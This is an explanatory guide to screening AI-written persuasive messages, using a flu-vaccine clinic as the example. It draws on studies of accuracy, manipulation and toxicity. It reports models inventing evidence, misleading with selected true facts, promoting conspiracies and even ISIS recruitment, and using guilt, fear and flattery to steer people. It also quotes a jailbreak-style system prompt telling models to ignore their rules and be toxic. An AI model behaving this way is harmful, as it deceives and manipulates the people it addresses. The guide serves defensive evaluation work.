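The 2025 experiments also show how an operator can unintentionally make a model less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective strategy, supplying plenty of facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

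The researchers then used a model with web search to score the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Overall, 81% scored above 50, which counted as accurate, but the share was lower under the most persuasive instruction.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to supply facts | Accurate claims under other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
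| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Selecting replies for persuasiveness had a similar but smaller effect. In one experiment, the researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose the one it rated most persuasive. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. An operator who keeps the prompt with the best persuasiveness ratings is also selecting for persuasiveness, but more slowly.

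The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also showed no additional persuasive benefit once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims may appear because a model asked for many facts runs out of well-founded ones, although the experiments didn't test this. Asking the model for "lots of evidence" is therefore risky for the clinic unless the prompt supplies that evidence.

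Recipients can't be relied on to notice the errors. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. So if the clinic's patients rate a message as convincing and informative, or don't complain about it, that isn't evidence that it is true.

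### When the cause itself is false

A model might argue better for true conclusions because there is more good evidence for them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its likelihood of being true from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. A later fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

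The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. In the second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant in either experiment, so arguing against the theory had no detectable advantage on average. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after the model argued for a conspiracy.

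Arguing for the truth was more effective on some other measures. Arguments against a theory were more likely to produce large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. When a model corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, belief fell below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, people wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation. Those who had heard the case against a theory became far less willing to share posts supporting it, while the case in favour had little effect on what people would share.

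In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments this time. When it argued for a conspiracy, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% in the second experiment to 5.9%, and the rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. When it argued against a conspiracy, it was about as persuasive as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points.

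Part of the drop came from the model making no attempt to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it had started to set out accurate facts, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. But the instruction also weakened the model's case when it did argue for the theory, reducing the effect to 64% of its size without the instruction.

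Instructing the model to be accurate made it much less able to spread a false belief, and didn't make it detectably less persuasive when it argued for the truth. This is encouraging for an operator with a sound case, and the clinic should certainly include such an instruction. However, the result comes from a single model talking to undecided people, and such instructions don't always work so well. According to a commentary on the voter experiments quoted by Nature Asia, models spread inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

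The instruction also left the model able to mislead with true statements, by picking out suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing two facts side by side so that a reader would infer a connection. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, an existing term for using the truth to create a false impression. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims across the first three experiments, arguments for conspiracies still increased belief in them. A rater who checks each sentence separately can therefore approve a message that leaves the reader with a false belief.

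### Whether a model will refuse a harmful cause

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, a study for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models refuse to write for a harmful cause, as an operator might hope. They drew up 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, attempts to undermine human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as abducting people for ransom. They told each model to persuade a user of a statement. The user was another model playing someone who initially disbelieved it.

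A third model judged whether each reply was a persuasion attempt, meaning content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. Attempts counted whether or not they succeeded. This avoids exposing real people to arguments for kidnapping, and it includes arguments that fail with most people but may still work on a vulnerable few.

Every model argued for the harmless statements, and many argued for harmful ones too. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a summary of the results, that GPT-4o refused on only 10% to 40% of the plainly harmful topics. Claude 4 Opus was among the more cautious models, but it still tried to persuade in around 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the simulated user to join the terrorist group ISIS.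 The researchers told Google, and by August 2025 the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme topics than earlier versions.

The fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues used the same method to judge attempts and gives newer figures for conspiracy theories. In a check, the automated judgements matched human coders' judgements 84% of the time, about as often as human coders matched one another. The researchers gave all four models the same instructions and left the developers' normal safeguards in place.

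| Model | Tried to promote the conspiracy | False claims when told to promote it | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%. So a capable model can resist such instructions, but in early 2026 most of the leading models didn't. Claude's rate of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini, and it was at least as persuasive, which is another sign that a model can mislead people without relying heavily on falsehoods.

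These rates change from one version to the next, and they describe flagrant requests. An operator is more likely to promote an unsuitable loan or an unproven supplement, and the prompt may look like ordinary marketing. The fact that a model wrote the messages is no evidence that the cause is acceptable.

The rubric also can't establish whether the messages serve a good purpose. The clinic's seven questions are based on the assumption that its patients should hear about flu vaccination. A company selling a useless supplement could adapt the same questions, write a fact sheet containing only its own claims, and give every message a passing rating. Someone should therefore approve the purpose before anyone drafts a prompt, preferably someone who doesn't benefit if the messages work. They need to know what recipients will do if persuaded, who might be worse off, and whether independent evidence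 supports the main claim. At the clinic, a doctor should confirm which patients should have the vaccine and which should not get the message.

### Checking a message claim by claim

Once someone has approved the cause, raters can check what the messages say about it. The researchers who measured accuracy in these experiments split the text into separate factual statements and checked each one. Asking whether a whole message "seems accurate" is a poor method, because a fluent paragraph with one wrong date will usually seem accurate.

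Costello and colleagues automated the process. One model extracted the factual claims from each reply, leaving out opinions, advice and rhetoric. It then discarded claims too vague to check and noted whether each remaining claim supported the side the reply argued for. A second model searched the web and scored the claims from 0 to 100, and those below 40 counted as false. Hackenburg and colleagues used a cutoff of 50 in the 2025 study, so the two projects' error rates aren't directly comparable. They also compared a subset of their automated scores with those of professional fact-checkers and found a correlation of 0.84. This is high enough to show which of two prompts produces more accurate text, but the verdict on any single claim could still be wrong.

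The clinic needs a stricter check, though it can be a simpler one. Much of the information in its messages isn't on the web, such as the date of a patient's last vaccination or the hours of a Saturday session. The clinic should check claims against a short list of fixed sources: the patient's record, a fact sheet that a clinician has approved, and its own timetable and statistics.

Suppose the model writes this to an invented patient called Margaret:

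> Hello Margaret. You last had a flu jab in October 2023. At 78, you're more likely than a younger adult to need hospital care if you catch flu. The jab halves that risk. At our Mill Road branch, nobody over 75 who had it last winter went into hospital with flu. It's free for you, and you can walk in any Saturday morning.

The rater first writes out each claim as a sentence that makes sense without the rest of the message. "The jab halves that risk" becomes "The flu jab halves a 78-year-old's risk of needing hospital care for flu", because nobody can check the claim without knowing which risk it means. The greeting contains nothing to verify except the name. The rater then looks up each claim in the source that should cover it. The message and the entries below are fictional.

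| Claim | What the source shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret is 78. | Record: 78. | Supported |
| Her last flu jab was in October 2023. | Record: October 2024. | Contradicted |
| Flu is more likely to put a 78-year-old in hospital than a younger adult. | Fact sheet: the same. | Supported |
| The jab halves a 78-year-old's risk of needing hospital care for flu. | Fact sheet: the jab lowers the risk. No figure. | Not covered |
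| No vaccinated patient over 75 at Mill Road went into hospital with flu last winter. | Clinic statistics: correct. | Supported |
| The jab is free for her. | Fact sheet: free from age 65. | Supported |
| She can walk in any Saturday morning. | Timetable: Saturdays, by appointment only. | Contradicted |

Four of the seven claims are supported, two are wrong and one has no source. The message fails, since a single wrong claim is enough to fail it. Averages are useful for comparing models, but this message would still lead Margaret to turn up on Saturday without an appointment.

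Claims that the fact sheet doesn't cover need their own verdict, "not covered", because raters will be tempted to settle them themselves. A rater who searches for "flu jab halves risk" may well find a page that supports it, but based on a different age group or winter. It is safer to fail the claim and refer it to the clinician who looks after the fact sheet, who can add a figure with its source or rule the claim out, so that the next rater won't have to decide.

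After checking the claims, the rater rereads the whole message and writes down what Margaret would probably conclude from it. Here she might well think that the vaccine had kept Mill Road's older patients out of hospital. But the clinic's statistics show that no *unvaccinated* patient over 75 at that branch went into hospital with flu either, so the sentence, though true, is no evidence that the vaccine worked. The rater should fail it for the impression it gives. Only this second reading would catch the problem, and only if the rater has the missing fact, so a fact sheet needs to include the context for any striking statistic as well as the number.

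The clinic can also use the verdicts to decide what to change. For the wrong date, it should first check which date its software put into the prompt. If the software supplied October 2023, rewording the instructions won't help. If it supplied October 2024, the model made the mistake, and the clinic could have the software insert the date into a fixed sentence instead of asking the model to write it. The clinic can also add the booking rules to the prompt, tell the model to use only statistics from the fact sheet, and remove the Mill Road figure. It then needs to check new outputs, because a revision that removes one false claim may introduce another.

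Checking 200 messages this way could mean verifying about 1,400 claims, but many will be repeats. The clinic can check "the jab is free from age 65" once and reuse the result wherever the claim appears with the same meaning. Software can compare ages and dates with the records. The raters can then spend their time on unfamiliar claims and on the second reading.

Even a low error rate per claim can produce many messages with errors. When GPT-4o argued *against* conspiracies under the accuracy instruction, 4% of its claims were false. If the clinic's model had the same error rate, and errors occurred independently, a seven-claim message would have a 1 − 0.96⁷, or about 25%, chance of containing at least one false claim. For a three-claim message, the chance would be about 12%. The real rate for flu reminders could be much lower, especially with a good fact sheet, but messages with fewer claims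 would still be less likely to contain an error. If each claim added 0.3 points of persuasion, as in the political conversations, cutting four claims would reduce persuasion by about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale.

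## Checking for manipulative tactics

A message can pass every claim check and still put unfair pressure on the reader. "We kept an appointment free for you last winter and you didn't come" may be true, but its purpose is to make the patient feel guilty. So far the clinic's rubric covers such tactics with a single question about guilt, false urgency and exaggerated fear. The largest body of evidence on how often models use manipulative tactics, and whether they work, comes from experiments published by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind in March 2026.

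### How the DeepMind experiments worked

The researchers ran nine studies with Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the subject, they rated a policy such as police use of live facial recognition, split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious.

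The researchers then put each person at random into one of three groups:

- **Cards only.** People read six cards that favoured one side and had no contact with a model.
- **Goal only.** People chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. Its prompt gave it a side to argue for, without the participant knowing, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.
- **Goal and tactics.** People had the same kind of chat, but the prompt also told the model to use specific manipulative cues.

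Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and made two decisions. One was whether to do something free, such as sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser. The other was whether to use some of their bonus, by donating it to a campaign group, investing it, or trading it for a trial of the supplement. These offers weren't real either, and the researchers debriefed people afterwards.

The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning a group of people, making someone doubt the people and institutions around them, making someone doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They chose these from the longer list by El-Sayed and colleagues after asking outside experts which cues most threatened people's ability to decide for themselves. An LLM judge checked every reply in the policy studies for the cues. The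 researchers had validated the judge only on policy, so they reported no cue counts for finance or health.

### Manipulative text from a harmless-looking prompt

When instructed to use manipulative cues, the model included at least one in 30.3% of its replies. When given only a goal and told not to deceive, it still did so in 8.8%. The most common cues were appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt.

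The 8.8% figure matters more for prompt screening, because an operator could read the goal-only prompt and find little to object to. It asks the model to argue for something and tells it to be honest. But a model can avoid deception and still appeal to guilt, fear or contempt for other people, so reading a persuasive prompt isn't enough to approve it.

If the clinic's prompt produced cues at the same rate, they would appear in about 18 of the 200 sample messages and 17,600 of the 200,000 sent to patients. The raters would almost certainly see some of them. The greater danger is that they would approve those messages, because the rubric included no guidance on what to look for. The rate for flu reminders could be quite different, since political arguments give far more opportunities to disparage someone.

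Giving the model a side to argue for seems to bring out most of the cues. Every human participant chatted with a model that had a side, but the researchers also generated conversations in which another model played the participant. In these, cues appeared in 1.9% of replies when the prompt told the model to help the person reach a decision, 22.3% when it gave the model a side, and 64.5% when it also told the model to manipulate. The last two figures are more than double those for real people, so simulated recipients don't reliably show the exact rate. The jump from 1.9% to 22.3% is still concerning, because every persuasive prompt gives the model a side.

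Other tests with simulated recipients suggest which parts of a prompt lead models to use more manipulative tactics. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes PersuSafety, a test of eight older models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It includes 472 persuasion tasks with harmful goals and 100 with ethically neutral ones. GPT-4o played the person being persuaded, and an LLM judge scored each of 15 unethical tactics from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

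Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the harmful tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. The researchers scored each model only on the tasks it accepted, so they compared the models on different sets of tasks. Even so, a model's refusal of harmful tasks isn't evidence that it will argue fairly for a good cause.

The neutral tasks are closer to the clinic's situation. When the prompt described the recipient's emotional weaknesses, Claude's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. Pressure on the persuader, such as a time limit or a penalty for failure, had a smaller effect, raising GPT-4o's average across all tactics from 0.24 to 0.29. The clinic should therefore be wary of adding notes such as "anxious" or "recently widowed" to the patient details in its prompt, and it has no reason to tell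 the model about its vaccination target.

A better system prompt can help, though not with every model. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 scenarios with 13 models, again with GPT-4o as the simulated user, and scored 15 tactics from 0 to 10. They then told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity, completeness and the user's autonomy first. Its score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.03 points and its score for encouraging dependence by 1.41, but some other tactics increased, including obfuscation. The same instruction made almost no difference to how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. The clinic could reasonably add an instruction of this kind that names the tactics to avoid, then rate new outputs for every tactic.

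### Whether the tactics change minds

In the DeepMind experiments, influence did not reliably increase with manipulation. The table shows the percentage of people who changed sides among those who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards. The percentages are calculated from the paper's participant counts.

| Subject | Cards only | Goal only | Goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
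| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Public policy allows the clearest comparison because it is the only subject with counts of manipulative cues. The prompt that asked for tactics produced more than three times as many replies with cues, but the two chat groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes: switching sides, strengthening an existing view, signing a petition or donating.

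The clinic shouldn't conclude that manipulation never works, because the health results were different. The prompt with instructions to use manipulative tactics persuaded significantly more people to switch supplements than the goal-only prompt did, and it strengthened more people's existing preference. It also strengthened more people's preferences in finance. Without cue counts for health and finance, nobody can tell whether the manipulative cues were responsible. The prompts also differed in more than the number of cues they produced, because the goal-only prompt banned deception and the other didn't.

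A smaller experiment also found that a list of tactics added little. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

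One group of people had a neutral assistant. A second group had an assistant with a hidden goal of steering them towards a particular harmful option. A third group's assistant had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option: purchases | Switched to a harmful option: emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
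| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. For purchases, the abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with the hidden goal, which doesn't change the overall picture. Giving the assistant the list of tactics made no detectable difference to how many people switched. But the paper breaks down the tactics only for the assistant that had the list, and the other may have used many of them without it. Sabour and colleagues therefore show that a model can steer people badly without being given a list of manipulative tactics, but not that the tactics are harmless.

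Most people didn't notice the manipulation. In the purchase decisions, 87% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal called the assistant helpful, and about 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the list. So the clinic can't rely on patients to report manipulation, and the crudest messages may be the most likely to draw complaints.

### What the links between cues and persuasion mean

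Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people were more likely to change their minds in conversations that contained a particular cue. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning a group and sowing doubt about the people and institutions around someone were each associated with more change in belief.

The researchers assigned the prompts at random, but the cues emerged during the conversations, so we can't conclude that guilt puts people off or that contempt for others wins them over. A model might turn to guilt or fear only after someone has repeatedly disagreed with it, in which case the person's resistance came first. Maligning may be more common on certain topics, and opinions on those topics may be easier to change for some other reason. A long conversation also has more room for cues of every kind, and for ordinary arguments.

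Some of the links may also be due to chance, because the researchers compared each of the more common cues with four outcomes and did not correct for the number of comparisons. At the usual threshold, about one in 20 tests will look significant where no link exists. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. King (2026), who announced the study for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, also says that understanding which tactics cause harm will take more research.

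Results from simulated users suggest the opposite. Yue and colleagues found that the more a model manipulated, the less the simulated user resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. Of the individual tactics, emotional blackmail, which closely resembles the guilt appeal, was most strongly linked to lower resistance. However, each data point was an average of 200 conversations, which hides much of the variation between them. An LLM judge did the scoring, and heavy manipulation in a conversation might have made it more likely to rate the user as giving in. *When LLMs Manipulate* by Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), a small study of real people, also found a stronger response to stronger cues, but its index of response included emotional reactions as well as compliance.

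Settling the question would take an experiment that adds a manipulative cue to some messages at random. The clinic shouldn't run it on patients, because that would mean deliberately manipulating some of them. It also doesn't need the answer for screening, because manipulation does process harm whether or not it works.

### Why another setting may give different results

The model's advantage over the cards was largest in finance and smallest in health, where the goal-only model was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences between supplements. This may be partly because the health cards contained reviews from a supposed focus group, which could have been more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. People also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive in the health studies, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards on medical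 topics. We can't tell from these results how persuasive a real clinic's message would be to its own patients.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12. But these comparisons combined all three groups, including the people who only read cards, so they show that samples from different countries changed their minds or spent their bonuses at different rates without isolating the effect of manipulation. The policies, funds and sums of money also differed between countries. A clinic in Mumbai would have little reason to assume that a British result applied to its patients, but it couldn't tell from these figures whether its patients would be easier or harder to manipulate.

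An operator also can't choose a model based on how well it behaved at a different task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six leading models in settings that included selling a product, debating and bargaining. Their rankings of the models from most to least manipulative in each of five settings had almost nothing in common (an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in the sales test.

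The sales test also suggests which messages the clinic should read most closely. The models answered a buyer's questions about a product that was good, mixed or defective. How often they misled the buyer depended more on the quality of the product than on whether the prompt permitted or prohibited manipulation. If vaccination messages follow the same pattern, manipulation will be most common when the honest case for the vaccine is weakest. A healthy 25-year-old has less to fear from flu than Margaret does at 78, so the model may use more manipulative tactics on the younger patient. The clinic's sample should therefore include many young, healthy patients.

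### Turning the cues into questions

The clinic can replace the fourth question in its rubric with eight more specific ones, based on the cues in the DeepMind study. Each question below comes with an invented message that fails it and a legitimate message that a careless rater might confuse with the failure. The legitimate messages, in the last column, pass only if they are true.

| Question for the rater | Fails | Passes |
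|---|---|---|
| Does it describe dangers at their real size? | "Without the jab, this winter could easily be your last." | "At 78, you're more likely than a younger adult to need hospital care if you catch flu." |
| Does it avoid making the patient feel like a bad person? | "Our nurses work so hard for you. Please don't let them down again." | "If you can't come, please cancel so that someone else can have the appointment." |
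| Does it avoid blaming or belittling any group? | "Flu keeps coming back because selfish people refuse the jab." | "Flu spreads more easily when fewer people are vaccinated." |
| Does it avoid undermining the patient's trust in other people and institutions without good reason? | "Ignore what your family and the news tell you about vaccines." | "You may have heard that the jab can give you flu. It can't, because it contains no live virus." |
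| Does it respect the patient's own memory and judgement? | "You may feel well, but at your age you can't really tell." | "We have no record of a flu jab last winter. If that's wrong, please let us know." |
| Does it promise only what the clinic can deliver? | "Book now and you'll never wait for an appointment again." | "Book online and we'll text you a reminder the day before." |
| Does it leave the patient free to differ from other people? | "All your neighbours have had theirs. Don't be the odd one out." | "Last winter, 8 in 10 of our patients over 75 had the jab." |
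| Is any deadline or shortage real? | "Only a few doses left! Book within the hour." | "Our last flu session this year is on 12 December." |

Several of these questions can be answered only by checking facts. "Our last flu session is on 12 December" is a helpful reminder if it matches the timetable, and false urgency if the clinic has sessions all through January. The rater can't tell which from the wording, so they need the same sources as for the claim check, plus a record of vaccine stocks. The DeepMind study's definition of false urgency includes pressuring people by "emphasising a limited timeframe", which a rater could easily apply to a true deadline. Asking whether the deadline is real avoids that mistake.

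Appeals to fear are harder to judge, because an accurate warning can also frighten people. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) discusses a definition of manipulation broad enough to include images of the dangers of smoking, which aren't necessarily bad for the viewer. For the clinic, the test should be whether the message makes the danger seem larger or more certain than the fact sheet does.

Raters can't use a fact sheet to decide whether a message is guilt-tripping. Both examples in the table mention how a missed appointment affects other people, but the one that passes gives the patient something useful to do about it, while the one that fails accuses her of letting people down. Raters will disagree about cases in between, so the clinic should collect examples during the trial round and add the decisions to the rubric. Raters should also copy out the words that made them answer "no",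 so that the person revising the prompt can see whether the same phrase or the same kind of patient keeps coming up.

The eight cues leave out some common tactics. When Sabour and colleagues gave their assistant a list of tactics, it seldom used guilt or urgency. It used the tactic of making people feel good much more often, in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases. Another 23% of the purchase replies used diversion. A message that flatters a patient into booking, or changes the subject when it should mention side effects, could pass all eight questions. The rubric's final question, on whether the rater would send the message as it stands, can catch some such messages, but only if raters know that warmth can also be a manipulative tactic.

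*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps responded when users said goodbye. Across five apps, an average of 37.4% of the responses were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% to 59%, while a sixth app produced none. Some of the responses ignored the user's wish to leave. A reminder service can similarly make it easy to book and hard to decline. The clinic could add a ninth question: "Does it make saying no as easy as saying yes?" The message "Reply YES to book or REMIND ME to decide later" would fail, and adding "or NO to stop these reminders" would fix it.

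## Checking for toxic and biased text

Insults are among the easier faults for raters to spot, and models now produce far fewer of them than in 2020. Bias has been harder to reduce. A message can be warm, true and free of manipulative cues, and still be part of a pattern where one group of patients gets worse messages than another.

### How researchers first measured toxic output

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the test that most later work borrows from. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, cut each in half, and gave models the first half as a prompt to continue. They deliberately included many offensive sentences, so about 22,000 of the prompts were toxic and 77,000 were not.

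GPT-3 generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Perspective API, an automated service, estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that each continuation was rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Continuations that scored 0.5 or more counted as toxic. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the harmless ones.

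That 50% is the share of prompts with at least one toxic text among 25 outputs, so the share of individual outputs that are toxic can be much lower. If every output had the same independent chance of being toxic, a chance of about 2.7% would be enough to reach 50% (1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁵ ≈ 0.5). The two measures also differ widely for GPT-2. Gehman and colleagues found at least one toxic text in 25 for 48% of harmless prompts. In a later replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), 4.2% of the model's individual outputs were toxic.

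The scoring service also made mistakes. It agreed with the researchers on 80% of a sample of GPT-2's texts. The researchers warn that such tools overestimate toxicity in sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". Blocking a list of swear words and slurs lowered GPT-2's figure only from 48% to 43%.

By 2023, models refined with human feedback did much better. *DecodingTrust*, a 2023 study by Wang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Illinois, Stanford and elsewhere, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,200 harmless prompts and 1,200 especially provocative ones from the same collection. The models received either an ordinary system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") or one that told them to ignore OpenAI's rules and prefer toxic language. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic output in 25, again scored by Perspective API.

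| Model | System prompt | Harmless prompts | Provocative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | None | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 1.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 0.3% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Told to be toxic | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | Told to be toxic | 100% | 100% |

The toxicity probability was around 32% after text chosen to provoke the model, and about 1% or less after harmless text. A summary by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, says the 32% followed "benign prompts", but only the system prompt was benign.

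GPT-3's figure for harmless prompts was 31% in this study and 50% in 2020, although both teams tested its largest version. Their settings differed, and *TriEval* (2026) notes that Perspective API can change between versions, so rates from different years aren't strictly comparable.

The clinic's prompt is closer to the harmless case because it contains only a name, an age and a date. A prompt that includes a customer's furious complaint and asks for a reply is closer to the provocative case, so a company that uses one should show its raters outputs written in response to such complaints.

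### What a persona does

Operators often give the model a character, such as "a friendly nurse". Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, told the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to speak exactly like one of 90 personas, including politicians, dictators, athletes and generic characters. The model then commented on more than 120 subjects, such as countries, religions and professions, and completed 2,000 phrases from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The researchers scored about half a million outputs with Perspective API.

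For the comments, the average score was 0.11 with no persona, 0.06 for "a good person", 0.40 for dictators and 0.62 for "a bad person". These averages overstate the risk in ordinary use because the researchers mostly asked the model to "say something bad about" each subject and kept the highest score from five attempts. They also don't measure the share of messages that were toxic. Even the milder request "Say something about" produced scores above 0.5 in more than 8% of responses.

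Unremarkable personas can change a model's behaviour, as "a bad person" does. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2025) tested seven older models with 162 personas and with 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant". The paraphrases served as a control, since any rewording can alter what a model writes. In every model and every test, results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases. Accuracy differed by as much as 38.6 percentage points between the best and worst personas.

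The models in that study chose from fixed answers, so the results don't show how the persona "a friendly nurse" would change the wording of the clinic's reminders. They do suggest that the clinic should treat a new persona as a new prompt and rate fresh outputs.

### How the problem has changed

Toxic replies to everyday prompts are now uncommon. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) ran the first 1,000 prompts from the 2020 collection through two open models, 100 times each. One model, OLMo, gave toxic replies 0.6% of the time, although some of the prompts were known to provoke them. That is about a seventh of GPT-2's rate in the replication, but the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

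Some models still produce toxic text when provoked. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports a stress test with prompts from ToxiGen, a collection designed around subtler hostility that doesn't trigger obvious filters. Between 34% and 40% of the replies from four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models were toxic. These models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and leading commercial models may well do better. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that toxic prompts often draw toxic replies, while harmless prompts mostly draw harmless ones.

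Some harmful text now has a kinder tone. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, tested six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, on social media posts by people in distress, many of whom were suicidal. They added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White" to the start of each post and left the rest unchanged. For comparison, they also ran every post with no added sentence, and with one saying the writer was a student or a teacher.

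The added sentence made little difference to whether a model recognised the risk of suicide or offered a crisis line, but it did change how some models explained the distress. Gemini attributed the distress to a marginalised identity, without any support from the post, in 4.6% of its replies to one set of posts and 8.7% to another, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for majority identities. For immigrants, the rates reached 14% and 34%. In one pair of replies from the same model, "your immigration status" replaced "financial worries".

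An LLM judge made these decisions, and a researcher who checked 50 of them disagreed with one. The effect varied between models, and Phi-4-mini hardly showed it. Guidelines developed with a clinician reduced the average across the six models from 1.9% to 0.3% on the first set of posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the second, though they also made the models less likely to mention the person's identity at all.

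A check for hostile language would probably pass replies that stereotype a patient in sympathetic terms. *Decoding the AI Pen* (Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem, text that offends by insinuation and gets past existing classifiers. The clinic's question about insults, threats and condescension should therefore include an example like "We know families like yours can find it hard to trust doctors." A model might write that sentence because of a patient's first name or surname, with nothing in the patient's record to support it.

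### Whether persuasive messages follow stereotypes

Messages meant to persuade also change with the recipient's group. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, for pairs of short messages. The requests in each pair differed by one word, for instance asking a "female" or a "male" coworker to swap lunch shifts. GPT-4o then compared the messages in each pair on 19 features of style. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, because an LLM judge may favour whichever text comes first.

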